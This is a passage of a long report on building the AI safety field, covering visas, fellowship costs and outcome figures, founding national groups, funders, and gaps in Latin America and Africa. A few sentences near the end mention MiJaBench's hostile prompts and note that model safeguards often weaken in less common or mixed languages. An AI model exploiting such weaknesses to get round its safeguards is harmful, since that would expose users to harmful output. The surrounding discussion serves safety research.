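Visas are the most obvious obstacle to placing people across borders. The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, warned that immigration rules were keeping researchers from the Middle East, Eastern Europe and Africa out of conferences and jobs in North America and Western Europe (Fortune, 2019). US rules have since become stricter. A proclamation of 16 December 2025 suspended entry for nationals of listed countries, including Afghanistan and Burma, who were outside the United States without a valid visa on 1 January 2026 (*Travel Restrictions*, 2025).

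Even well-qualified researchers face uncertainty over visas. Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, said the United States refused him a visa to return after he visited family in China. He announced he would move to London and continue his AI safety work there, according to Particle News' *Meta AI Researcher Denied U.S. Reentry on O‑1 Visa, Relocates to London*. Nobody has published an official reason for the refusal.

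Programmes can do a little about visa barriers. Constellation gives foreign applicants guidance on visas, and *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* describes London as a fallback for anyone who can't get into the United States. Fellows who go to London still need permission to enter Britain, and most of that summer's mentors were not there. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* treats people who miss out because of visas, location, money or timing as a separate group, since these reasons are unrelated to ability.

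Unpaid work is a less visible obstacle. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application without getting an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a trial task. MATS now says that applying takes one to two hours, but that can't include the later stages. Pivotal has shortened its main form to under an hour after working out how much time it was taking applicants. Our developer might spend 200 hours on SPAR and another 20 on applications before anyone pays her. If she gets a career-transition grant, it could cover some of that time.

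Remote programmes have to schedule calls across time zones. In the northern winter, a weekly call at 9 a.m. in Berkeley falls at a workable 7 p.m. in Johannesburg, but at 10.30 p.m. in Bengaluru and 1 a.m. the next day in Singapore. A mentor in London suits Asia much better, since 9 a.m. there is 5 p.m. in Singapore.

The shortage of senior people is the hardest to fix. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors, so they hire only people who can already work independently. AI is making this worse because it now does some of the work juniors used to do. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, while BlueDot estimates the field's whole workforce at only a few thousand. Some fellows will be counted more than once, since they often move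 from one programme to the next. Even so, a fellowship no longer automatically leads to a job.

American policy jobs usually require living in or near Washington, and European ones in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. People who want to run operations or build the field have few fellowships to apply to. Żurek thinks their best way in is through personal connections, which are hard to make from another continent. Her own break was a six-month fellowship that brought her to the San Francisco Bay Area.

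### Moving people or keeping them at home

The best argument for moving people is that there are few good mentors and most of them live near Berkeley or London. A developer who spends ten weeks in the same building can ask questions over lunch, and a senior researcher who has watched her work can vouch for her. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, the four most common answers to how the programme had helped were research or technical skill (32 respondents), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three are about becoming known and trusted, which gives the argument some support.

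The first argument for keeping people at home is cost. According to MATS, a fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, before housing and flights. That total is close to what ML4Good spends on a whole bootcamp for 20 people, though the programmes serve different purposes and an eight-day bootcamp won't turn anyone into a researcher. Moving people abroad can also cause losses at home that no programme's budget shows. If the developer was running the only AI safety group in Johannesburg, her move to London may end it. A policy adviser who understands South African law and knows people in the ministry is far more useful in Pretoria than in Berkeley.

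The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship gave Australians a cohort and an office without requiring them to emigrate. It ran for ten weeks in early 2026, seven of them in person. Its organisers wanted a second cohort in Melbourne but needed more applicants first, which is the usual difficulty with local programmes. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, has senior people travel instead. It planned to expand its Alignment Workshop series from two events a year to three and hold some in Asia and the Global South, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A visit of a few days can start a working relationship, but someone has to maintain it afterwards.

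For technical research, a temporary move seems better for those who can get a visa. Ten weeks is long enough to earn a reference, and the fellow can continue from home if the mentor agrees to supervise remotely. For people who do policy work or run local groups, I expect staying in their own country is better in most cases, because how useful they are depends on where they live. It is unclear how many fellows go home, since the programmes' headline results count jobs without breaking them down by country.

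### What the outcome figures count

Most programmes report the share of former participants who now work in the field.

| Programme | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security | No comparison with people it rejected |
| LASR Labs, London | 90% have gone on to work in the field | Appears only in recruitment posts |
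| Talos, European policy | 70% (58 of 83) | Appears only in a donation appeal |
| BlueDot | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition of the roles or number of graduates counted |
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time roles | No total number of participants |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic | Counts only one employer |

MATS reports its 80% figure alongside a total of 527 alumni. The earlier *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found a similar share, with 78% of respondents working on alignment, but only 72 people, or 46% of those who had finished the programme, responded. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found about 80%, based on more than 600 profiles across nine fellowships. Clay could only include people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he decided himself what counted as AI safety.

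The totals for different programmes can't be added together, because each programme a person has been through can count their later job as a success. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the Cambridge programme ERA, lists one fellow who had already taken a BlueDot course and another who had worked with Redwood Research.

People also disagree about which jobs count as successes. A reader of Kairos's announcement asked how it would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organiser of a university group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, and that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile because the safety field is so much smaller than the capabilities field. The reader was not convinced, and neither side gave figures.

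### Whether they would have come anyway

A fellowship's results include people who would have entered the field without it. Thomas-Walters looked at 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for their surveys. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she suspects people this motivated would often have found another way into the field.

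The estimates are much lower when assessors try to count only the people a programme brought into the field. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, paid Arb Research for an outside assessment in 2024. Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp. On the harshest assumption, that the camp converted nobody who didn't answer the survey, the figure was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. MATS's 80% isn't comparable with these figures because it includes everyone who works in the field, whatever brought them there.

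The 2023 survey, in which university groups were the most common career influence, also cannot show how many people would have entered the field without them. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative still cites the survey as a reason to found more groups.

Also in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tried to put the "anyway" into a formula. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs meant to fool them). For each participant, the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* calculates:

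QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt, from year 0 to year 60

Here s is the value of the person's type of job relative to a scientist's (10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student), and a is their ability. The integral contains the hours worked, the relevance of the research, productivity, a discount for later work and the chance that the person is still in AI. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

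On this basis, a well-funded student group produced 140 QARYs per $1 million and research stipends for undergraduates produced 340, compared with 170 for paying an excellent scientist directly. The summer course that the Center for AI Safety had run itself produced only 19. I wouldn't put much weight on any of these figures. Most of the inputs were quick guesses, as the Center said, and the same method gave an estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million for a $5,200 social event at a conference. The Center also pointed out that the unit gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

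The simplest example in the model shows that a programme's benefit can vary with what its students would have done otherwise, even if its job figures stay the same. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. If none of them would have done relevant research otherwise, that gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. If half would have done exactly the same work anyway, the benefit falls to 5.8 QARYs, or 29 per $1 million. If 80% would have, it falls to 11.6 per $1 million.

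Ryan Kidd of MATS objects that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, and that being indispensable to their careers matters less. How much earlier entry improves the result depends on how urgent the work is. The Center treated research as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, starting a career one year earlier is worth about a fifth of the whole career, so a programme in which half the students would not otherwise have entered the field and half enter a year early is worth 60% of one in which none would otherwise have entered. With no discount, the extra year is worth only 1/58 of a career and hardly changes the result.

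When a programme places someone in a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, it changes who works in the field but not how many people do. Thomas-Walters found almost nobody trying to measure this, although employers could say who their second choice was.

She proposes a fairly easy test of the first question. Fellowships score their applicants, and those just above and just below the cutoff are probably very similar. A programme could look up both groups after eighteen months and count how many in each work full time on AI safety. Most of the information is on LinkedIn, though past applicants may need to consent to having their scores used this way. Single cohorts are small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data.

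Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised the main objection. They expect the best three people at a bootcamp to achieve more than all the others combined, and we would learn nothing about those three from a comparison at the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right to me, and together they mean the comparison would be more useful for deciding whether to add ten places than whether a programme should exist.

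Another reader wanted MATS to go further and choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd replied that the mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and that a weaker cohort would waste their time when there may be only a few years left. That is a reasonable argument against a lottery, but comparing past applicants would take none of the mentors' time. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. ML4Good did publish its own impact assessment in response to the audit, including the survey's response rate and the full cost per outcome, and it aims to add a comparison group with its next cohort.

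## Starting groups where no national organisation exists

Someone who comes home from a bootcamp or fellowship may find that nobody else in their country works on AI safety, which leaves them with no group to join and no national organisation to ask for advice. ENAIS, Kairos and Coefficient Giving have each tried to find founders for new organisations, on very different scales.

### A plan for Europe

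In 2025 Marius Wenk, a field-builder in Zürich, proposed a European network much larger than ENAIS. His plan depends on strong national organisations, which he expects to coordinate without much help because the people who run them meet at conferences and can swap materials there. The network would concentrate on places that have no national organisation. It would advise people who want to start groups there, and it would need money to cover some of their first costs.

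The plan probably overestimates how well national organisations would coordinate without prompting. Established policy organisations did not coordinate over Claude Mythos, and the student groups that later met at the *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* had not coordinated either, though they were all in one small country. A network would therefore have to keep connecting the strong organisations while it started new ones, which would be hard for a team like ENAIS's, whose staff all have other jobs.

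### Three routes to a national organisation

Wenk describes three ways a country can get a national organisation. One is for the government to fund it, as Britain did when it put £100 million into what is now the AI Security Institute. He recommends this mainly to people who already know the right officials, since most European bureaucracies are slow. The money also depends on politics, though he points out that private donors also have power over the organisations they fund. A bigger problem is that a government institute has little reason to help student groups, so a country with an excellent institute could still need a national organisation.

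A few volunteers can also start a national group with a website, some social media accounts and a remote course. AI Safety Bulgaria (2024) announced that it had begun on 1 March that year and invited Bulgarians to write to its founder. Interest in AI was growing quickly in Bulgaria, which had its own new language model and was about to host an international AI olympiad for students, but the organisation thought safety was getting too little attention. It started with national online courses, which make sense where enough people across the country are interested but too few live in any one city.

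Wenk prefers to start with a local group, which tests the idea with few resources. If nobody comes, the organisers may have chosen the wrong city, but if the idea is bad or they are doing something wrong, they shouldn't expand. His example is EA Switzerland, which grew out of EA Geneva. An example from AI safety is Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), which began as a student group in Groningen and now also has chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, who is still a master's student, reports that more than 100 students have taken its course over at least nine rounds, and that it has worked with a nearby municipality on rules for using AI.

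France's CeSIA doesn't fit any of these routes exactly, because its parent organisation, EffiSciences, worked nationally from the start but concentrated on its founders' campuses.

### Whose name the network should use

Wenk suggested that the network begin under the name of an existing national organisation, so it could use that organisation's credibility when applying for grants. One reader thought the name would mislead people and attract less support. The reader also asked how a national organisation could expand abroad without sacrificing its work at home.

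Wenk agreed that the name might put people off, but he thought starting a network from nothing would be harder. He suggested that the national organisation contact its neighbours and hold a monthly call with them. Once the calls were working, it would advertise them, make joining easy and approach every field-building organisation it could find. Each member would contribute a little staff time, and the network would later get its own name, website and full-time coordinator.

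ENAIS already has its own name and a monthly call, so these steps would mostly duplicate what it has. The borrowed name would help only if it brought in money. Wenk's other suggestion, a grant application signed by several national organisations, seems better because it would show funders the same support without misleading anyone.

Wenk went on to help organise the Zurich AI Safety Day, which brought together more than 200 people from across Europe on 27 September 2025, according to *Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day*. *Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026) reported an average participant rating of 4.6 out of 5 and announced a two-day event for over 300 people in November 2026. National organisers can meet at such a conference, as the plan requires, but it doesn't start groups in countries that have none.

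### Calls for founders and directors

ENAIS has an open form for anyone who wants to start a city or national organisation. Any organiser can get an advice call. ENAIS keeps most of its hands-on support for people who would consider doing the work professionally for at least 20 hours a week. It makes exceptions for mid-career and senior professionals, who it thinks will attract others with similar experience. It refers students to Kairos, whose Pathfinder Fellowship supports only university groups.

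ENAIS has also chosen locations for new groups itself. Brussels had several think tanks working on AI policy but no AI safety group with paid staff, so ENAIS and members of EA Belgium asked for founders, advisers, volunteers and funders. Gergő Gáspár, then co-director of ENAIS, thought a paid organiser could introduce hundreds of professionals a year to AI safety through courses and help start university groups. *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* was a later call for someone to lead the organisation, and *Executive Director for AIS France* was a similar call from ENAIS and community builders from Paris.

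The Dutch search is the best documented. ENAIS's *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director* asked people to register interest in a job that did not yet have funding. The director would work 20 to 40 hours a week, and ENAIS hoped to offer a full-time salary of €45,000 to €78,000 a year. ENAIS was talking to funders about starting groups around the world and wanted to know how many suitable people there were. It would then either advertise the job openly or help the best candidates apply for grants themselves.

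A network with no money is sensible to look for candidates first, because funders want to know who will lead an organisation before they pay for it. However, the candidates bear most of the risk. Someone with a mortgage in Utrecht can't resign based only on an expression of interest, so the search may favour people who are young or have savings.

### Referral drives for university groups

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative has listed 36 priority universities and colleges in the United States, including Duke and Grinnell, to find students who could start a group. It asks its readers to refer students at these schools even if they seem unlikely to say yes. It also wants to hear from students with no interest in AI safety, because they can suggest names or post on campus mailing lists. Potential founders start with a 20-minute call that needs no preparation.

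According to the initiative, the main deterrents to founding a group are the time it takes and the discomfort of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. The initiative plans to offer advice and to lend organisers from its own team or other groups to take over some of the early work. One of its advisers, Tzu Kit Chan, has started or mentored more than 50 groups, mostly in the United States.

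The initiative began with American universities because its small team knows them best and because of the country's influence on AI. It expects to expand abroad. Until then, a student in a country with no AI safety group can get an introduction to somebody who might help, but probably won't find an organiser to share the work.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for people to found much larger organisations. It believes that part of a funder's job is to help create important organisations that don't yet exist, and that many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting something new. Its *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. Besides the public call, Coefficient Giving looks for founders through talent scouts, direct outreach and pitch days, and pays a bounty for successful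 referrals.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to develop an idea and a team | $200,000 to $2M | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed, to launch and grow | $2M to $20M | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20M to over $200M | Not stated |

Founders first send a short submission. Coefficient asks promising founders for a proposal and then invites them to a brief pitch meeting, though the strongest can skip the proposal. It aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. It filters out submissions that its systems identify as AI-written, and doesn't promise everyone a reply. An individual can get pre-seed money without a legal entity, but a seed grant requires one or a fiscal sponsor. Coefficient can generally fund work outside the United States, though this sometimes takes longer.

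Even the smallest Tailwind grant is too large for one new national group, but a network could apply for one to start several. Ten half-time organisers, paid at the bottom of the range in the Dutch advert, would cost about €340,000 over 18 months, excluding taxes, events and support staff. A pre-seed grant would comfortably cover this. It's unclear whether Coefficient would want to fund groups this way, because the call is for projects that take "a direct shot" at catastrophic risk, and field-building is less direct.

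It's too early to judge Tailwind by its results. A nine-month grant made on the day it launched would run until June 2027.

### Which attempts lasted

| Organisation | How it began | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Bulgaria | Volunteers, March 2024 | Listed as active in 2026 |
| CeSIA | Branch of EffiSciences, which students founded | Publishes the AI Safety Atlas |
| Safe AI Netherlands | Student group in Groningen | Chapters in three cities |
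| Safe AI Germany | Its director's own money, January 2026 | Listed as very active in 2026 |
| Dutch Network for AI Safety | ENAIS and Dutch organisers | Listed as active in 2026 |
| AI Safety Dublin | Help from ENAIS | A meetup in January 2025 |
| AIS Brussels | ENAIS call and director search | No known launch |
| AIS France | ENAIS director search | No known launch |

In October 2025 ENAIS named AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety as groups it had helped start. It didn't mention Brussels or France, but the list may not have been complete.

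The Dutch network is ENAIS's clearest success. It launched at an event in Amsterdam for which 37 people registered, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*. *In-person AI safety communities* describes it as hosting meetups and pointing people to learning opportunities, and neither source mentions a paid director. The original advert proposed much more, including courses, career advice, retreats and policy fellowships. The Netherlands was also an unusually easy place to start. The advert listed local groups in nine cities, from Groningen to Maastricht, so the country lacked only a national organisation. Wenk considers this a good position because the groups can create a prototype of one just by starting to coordinate.

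AI Safety Dublin's *Community* reports more than 200 members and lists three courses in 2024, but the last event it lists is a January 2025 meetup. The group may just have stopped updating its website. If it has also stopped meeting, it lasted only about a year after its first listed course.

Safe AI Germany (SAIGE, 2026) started without a network first searching for someone to found it. It received 69 applications for its first research programme and accepted 22. It adapted the programme from one run by AI Safety Saarland, a local group whose founder joined SAIGE's team. Within months it was also helping people set up groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. This supports Wenk's view that national organisations matter most, since a German organisation can find and advise founders in Nuremberg more easily than a European one. But when SAIGE published its plans, its director was still paying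 for everything, and retreats for local organisers had to wait for a grant.

These cases don't yet prove much about the claim, made by a reader of ENAIS's open call, that city and national groups are a fairly safe kind of AI safety organisation to start because the model was already proven. Local people started the best-established organisations, in Bulgaria, France and Groningen, without waiting to be recruited. But volunteer groups that fail quickly often leave no record, so we can't tell whether volunteer groups survive more often than groups with outside help.

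### What the Centre for Effective Altruism's record shows

Wenk wants AI safety to have an equivalent of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA has money to give and knows how to support new groups, and newcomers know where to find it. It has also had more time to develop, since it was founded in 2011 and most of the main AI safety organisations were founded in 2020 or later.

The best evidence that university groups work is the 2023 survey of career influences. It doesn't show that CEA's money was the reason they worked, because Open Philanthropy was still funding many EA university organisers directly at the time. The survey also can't show how many groups closed.

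EA groups have helped AI safety more directly by giving people practice at starting groups. Gáspár founded both EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary. Dušan Nešić, who was on ENAIS's board at the time of the Brussels call, founded EA Serbia and an AI safety hub there. Members of EA Belgium helped with that call, and a co-director of EA Netherlands signed the Dutch one. Former EA organisers are an obvious group to ask when a network is looking for founders in small countries, but relying on them would again leave out people who have never been involved in EA.

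### What the Good Food Institute's record shows

The Good Food Institute (GFI) has a cheaper model. Its student programme, the Alt Protein Project, grew from five groups to over 80 in about six and a half years, with more than 800 active members across 21 countries, according to GFI's *The Alt Protein Project welcomes 15 new student groups*. That is about ten per group. GFI's *The Alt Protein Project keeps growing* (2025) introduces 13 new groups from nine countries, including Nigeria and Türkiye.

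If every group received the $1,000 a year that Wenk reports, basic funding for 80 groups would cost $80,000 a year, roughly the top salary in the Dutch advert. GFI also provides training and, according to its *What is the Alt Protein Project?*, pairs each group with a mentor from its region. The staff time for this probably costs far more than the grants. A network that copied only the $1,000 would omit much of what the students get.

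With this support, the groups have held more than 11 conferences and symposia with over 1,500 attendees in total, according to GFI's *Alt Protein Project impact*. Canadian groups also worked with two outside organisations to create a student research fund of 25,000 Canadian dollars. These figures show that small grants can help start active groups in many countries, but they don't cover how many groups have closed or how many members went on to work on alternative proteins.

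The model also suits students best, because a university often provides rooms, a mailing list and new members every autumn. A national organisation has to pay for most of these things, and usually for a salary too, so $1,000 would cover little of its costs.

### Objections to starting groups from abroad

A network in another country may choose a founder who shares its ideas and writes good English over someone with better connections at home. ENAIS advertised its searches on the EA Forum, where people already close to the movement were most likely to see them. But it also consulted local people. Four of the seven signatories of the Dutch call led Dutch organisations or had founded groups in the Netherlands, and the Brussels team included one person who had lived in Belgium for 9 years and another who had lived there for 31.

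In a country with no group, a network may have nobody to consult. It could ask several volunteers to run a course together before it pays one of them, so that it can see how each of them works and consult the others. It can also give up control afterwards. PauseAI, for example, makes its national groups responsible for strategy in their own countries.

A weak first group may also take the place of a better one. Funders may assume the country already has what it needs, and officials who had a bad first meeting may not agree to another. Gáspár acknowledged the risks were much higher in Brussels than in other cities because of its importance to AI policy. He invited people to criticise the plan, especially anyone who thought the organisation would do more harm than good, and proposed leaving meetings with policymakers to existing think tanks.

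In the Netherlands, at least, the first group didn't keep others out. Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN) and the Dutch Network for AI Safety both work nationally, and SAIN lists the network among its collaborators. But a country with a dozen interested people probably couldn't support two organisations. I think the objection that a first group can keep others out is strong for a paid policy organisation in a capital city, but weak for a student reading group, which another student can easily replace. Funders can help by still considering other applicants from a country after making a grant there.

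The hardest problem is that a group's seed funding can run out before it finds local funding. A BlueDot Seed Grant covers 6 to 12 months, and few founders could secure money from a ministry or local donor in that time. Groups run by volunteers avoid a sudden collapse because nobody loses a salary, but the volunteers may run out of time or savings. Tailwind lets founders apply for more funding before their first grant ends, even after three months. This is a good rule that other funders of small groups could copy.

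A new group can also lose its adviser. When ENAIS looked for a new director in 2025, it let that person decide whether to keep helping city and national groups. A funder that wants a group to last should therefore commit to a second year from the start, on conditions the founder can control, such as running two courses. The network could simply keep funding student groups. Ten years of basic funding at GFI's rate would cost $10,000, less than half the cost of a half-time organiser for one year at the bottom of the Dutch range.

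## Which regions are reached and which are not

A funder willing to promise a student group ten years of basic funding still has to find out which countries have no group. No reliable public count of AI safety organisations, staff or grants by country seems to exist, so most of this section relies on partial counts and on people's descriptions of their own regions.

### What the counts can show about location

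In spring 2026, MATS commissioned the most ambitious attempt to count the field, paying an independent contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety and determine or estimate its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor described the work in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* and expected MATS to publish a formal report later that year, but MATS does not appear to have done so by early December.

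An earlier count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), sorts organisations by the kind of work they do. It found 49 organisations with 500 full-time staff in non-technical work such as governance, and estimated that both numbers were growing by about 30% a year. A reader who works at a Cambridge research centre on the list objected that it was listed with 25 staff, although perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most powerful AI systems. If that's right, the count includes about 19 people too many at one British university. An organiser in Nigeria says the people working on AI safety in all of Africa "can be counted on two hands", so this one error could be larger than the total for Africa.

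Headcounts also count some people several times. The MATS contractor found one man listed in senior positions at four organisations. He had funded many safety groups for years and often ended up leading or advising them. The contractor, however, was not in any organisation's headcount.

Budgets overlap because the same money can pass through several organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers. A survey that adds the initiative's spending to the budgets of the groups it serves counts some money twice. Part of the initiative's spending is also unrelated to AI. Similarly, Non-Trivial, an online incubator for young researchers, devotes only an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI risk.

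Grant databases track individual payments. *Announcing Trace* reports that Manifund's Trace database covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at launch, in over 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients. But AI assigned most of the subject labels, and *Trace* uses its own best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. It puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but itemises only 9% of that, so readers can't tell which regions received the other $43 million or so.

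Even an itemised grant record can give the wrong location. A group in Nairobi with a fiscal sponsor in California, for example, may be listed as a Californian recipient. In 2025 the foundation Luminate gave $110,000 for AI Safety Asia, which is based in Manila. Luminate's record of the grant, *DotAsia Foundation*, is named after the organisation that received the money and appears under the heading "Information Ecosystems", so someone searching for AI safety grants in the Philippines would miss it.

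The programmes' own participant counts are probably the best geographic evidence available.

| Programme and round | Who it counts | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 people doing research remotely | 55 |
| AI Safety Collab, spring 2025 | 236 people on an introductory course | More than 30 |
| Pathfinder, autumn 2025 | 65 organisers of university groups | 11 |

Kairos's remote research programme, SPAR, reached 55 countries, while Pathfinder, its programme for university groups, reached 11. Remote research needs only an interested person with an internet connection, whereas a university group needs an organiser who can gather others. Because Kairos runs both programmes, the gap isn't due to one organisation being better known abroad than another. The paid residential fellowships are mostly in Berkeley and London.

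Some funders also require or prefer applicants in particular places. According to Manifund, the $5 million safety fund that the company Mercor announced in September 2026 accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain. The Foresight Institute strongly prefers to fund people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, though it has added a community site in Cape Town.

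### Buenos Aires and the programmes that closed

A Brazilian researcher mapped Latin America's AI safety work in 2026, which makes the region easier to describe than most. The map includes only work related to catastrophic risk, and the researcher acknowledges that its coverage is strongest for Brazil and thin for Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean.

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest and most established group in the region, with a couple of hundred members. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it, and it draws on the University of Buenos Aires. Students can start with an in-person course that BAISH runs with BlueDot, then join weekly workshops where members rebuild recent safety papers in code. BAISH also has a club for presenting papers and holds short research sprints. The last step is AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), a six-month scholarship that provides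 a mentor and a stipend and is meant to lead to a first paper.

The members have published research on whether a model's written reasoning can reveal what it is about to do, and on whether AI systems can help people supervise them by debating each other. They have also built a toolkit to make tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers more robust, and looked for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. Established researchers abroad co-wrote some of the papers. Much of the work began at weekend hackathons run by Apart Research, which holds them internationally, and went on to workshops at academic conferences.

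Hackathons suit volunteers, but following up a weekend's result often takes months of work and a computing budget. No university in Latin America has a technical AI safety laboratory with its own academic posts, so a BAISH member who finds a promising result has no obvious local employer to pay for the next six months. The map's writer considers this the region's biggest gap. Senior people who could supervise are also scarce, because the region's oldest AI safety effort began only in 2022.

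Two of Latin America's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, have already closed. Brazilians founded Condor Camp, and the fellowship ran at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. It isn't clear why either ended, but both attracted enough interest to start, which suggests that the difficulty was in sustaining them. Without the fellowship, a student in Mexico City still has BlueDot, AI Safety Collab and SPAR, which are all remote.

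Smaller organisations remain active in Latin America. AI Safety Brazil covers risks ranging from biased algorithms to catastrophes, and CEGIA brings AI safety into Brazilian governance debates. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, based in Spain, works in Spanish on global catastrophic risks, including those facing Latin America. The LANAIS network connects people across several Latin American countries.

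### Who pays in Latin America

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been the main funder of AI safety field-building in Latin America. The map's writer believes its grants there total roughly $800,000, in a handful of payments. In 2025, Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety, an average of about $960,000 a day, which is more than its estimated total for Latin America.

Manifund, the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds have supported community programmes in Latin America. The national science councils of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. The region's larger AI grants have gone to projects outside safety. For example, the development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business backed LatamGPT, a language model trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages.

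These groups are fragile because they depend on American donors connected to effective altruism (EA). When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its charitable funding ended, and EA groups across the region had to cancel outreach. This dependence also makes local institutions wary. A university in São Paulo that might host a safety group permanently has reason to ask whose agenda it would be adopting, and without a permanent host the group remains dependent on the same donors.

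Governments have not filled the gap. Latin American AI bills mostly follow the EU's AI Act, with its risk tiers and protections for fundamental rights. The 2026 map found no bill that sets a threshold for the computing power used in training or addresses loss of control of AI. It also found no working AI safety institute in the region. Brazil said at the Paris AI summit that it would build one focused on environmental uses. Separately, the think tanks CEBRI and ITS Rio have proposed a Brazilian "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" that would advise the government but not regulate. The proposal has no legal mandate or budget.

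### Fit in, build parallel, or reshape

The 2026 map sorts the region's work into three approaches. One is to "fit in", which means joining an existing institution in the North. Renan Araújo, a Brazilian at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Clarissa Rios Rojas, a Peruvian at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, have done this. Most of the region's training still leads people abroad in the same way.

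To "build parallel" means acquiring local models, computing and institutions, on the theory that a country can't shape what it doesn't own. The clearest case is LatamGPT, which CENIA, a Chilean research centre, coordinates to promote sovereignty and better represent the region's languages. The map reports that a search for systematic safety tests of the model found none, so building a regional model does not automatically lead to regional safety research.

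The writer prefers to "reshape" methods from the North so that they serve the region and also change the global agenda. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s called this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. The best example is MiJaBench, a set of hostile prompts in English and Portuguese from the AKCIT centre and the Federal University of Goiás. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests aimed at different minority groups. Refusal rates can change sharply when only the targeted group changes, so a company that tested its model on one group could easily overestimate how safe the model is.

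Knowing local languages gives researchers outside the main centres an advantage. Safeguards often weaken when people write in less common languages or mix two languages, and corrections made in English frequently fail to carry over. A laboratory in San Francisco can hire Portuguese speakers, but it is less likely to employ someone who knows how Paraguayans mix Guaraní with Spanish. The map shows no Spanish safety test on MiJaBench's scale and no test of jailbreaks or hate speech in any indigenous language.

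The postures overlap despite their names. BAISH members fit in by working on questions that researchers in Berkeley also study, but they work from Buenos Aires. MiJaBench came from an established university group, apparently without help from the courses and fellowships that field-builders usually fund. A funder who wants more work like it might do better to fund existing language-technology groups than to start another reading group.

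### Africa

Africa has the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa (ILINA), where Cecil Abungu works, and the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. ML4Good has run its bootcamp in South Africa, which let people there attend a week of teaching without needing a visa but did not provide jobs afterwards. Kenya's government takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes.

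West Africa's efforts are newer and smaller. The organiser who put Africa's safety workforce at about ten people at most works from Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, and helps run courses on AI governance for AI Safety Nigeria. Most of the researchers, officials and practitioners who attend have never come across ideas such as alignment or loss of oversight, and they usually ask why nobody had told them about the subject before.

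The same organiser builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and finds that systems trained on Western data are often wrong about what counts as mental distress or acceptable behaviour in West Africa. Developers commonly use human ratings to adjust a model's behaviour, so if nearly all the raters live in rich Western countries, the model learns their norms. An answer that seems considerate in Ohio may then be useless or offensive in Kano. The organiser considers this an alignment problem because it concerns whose values a system learns.

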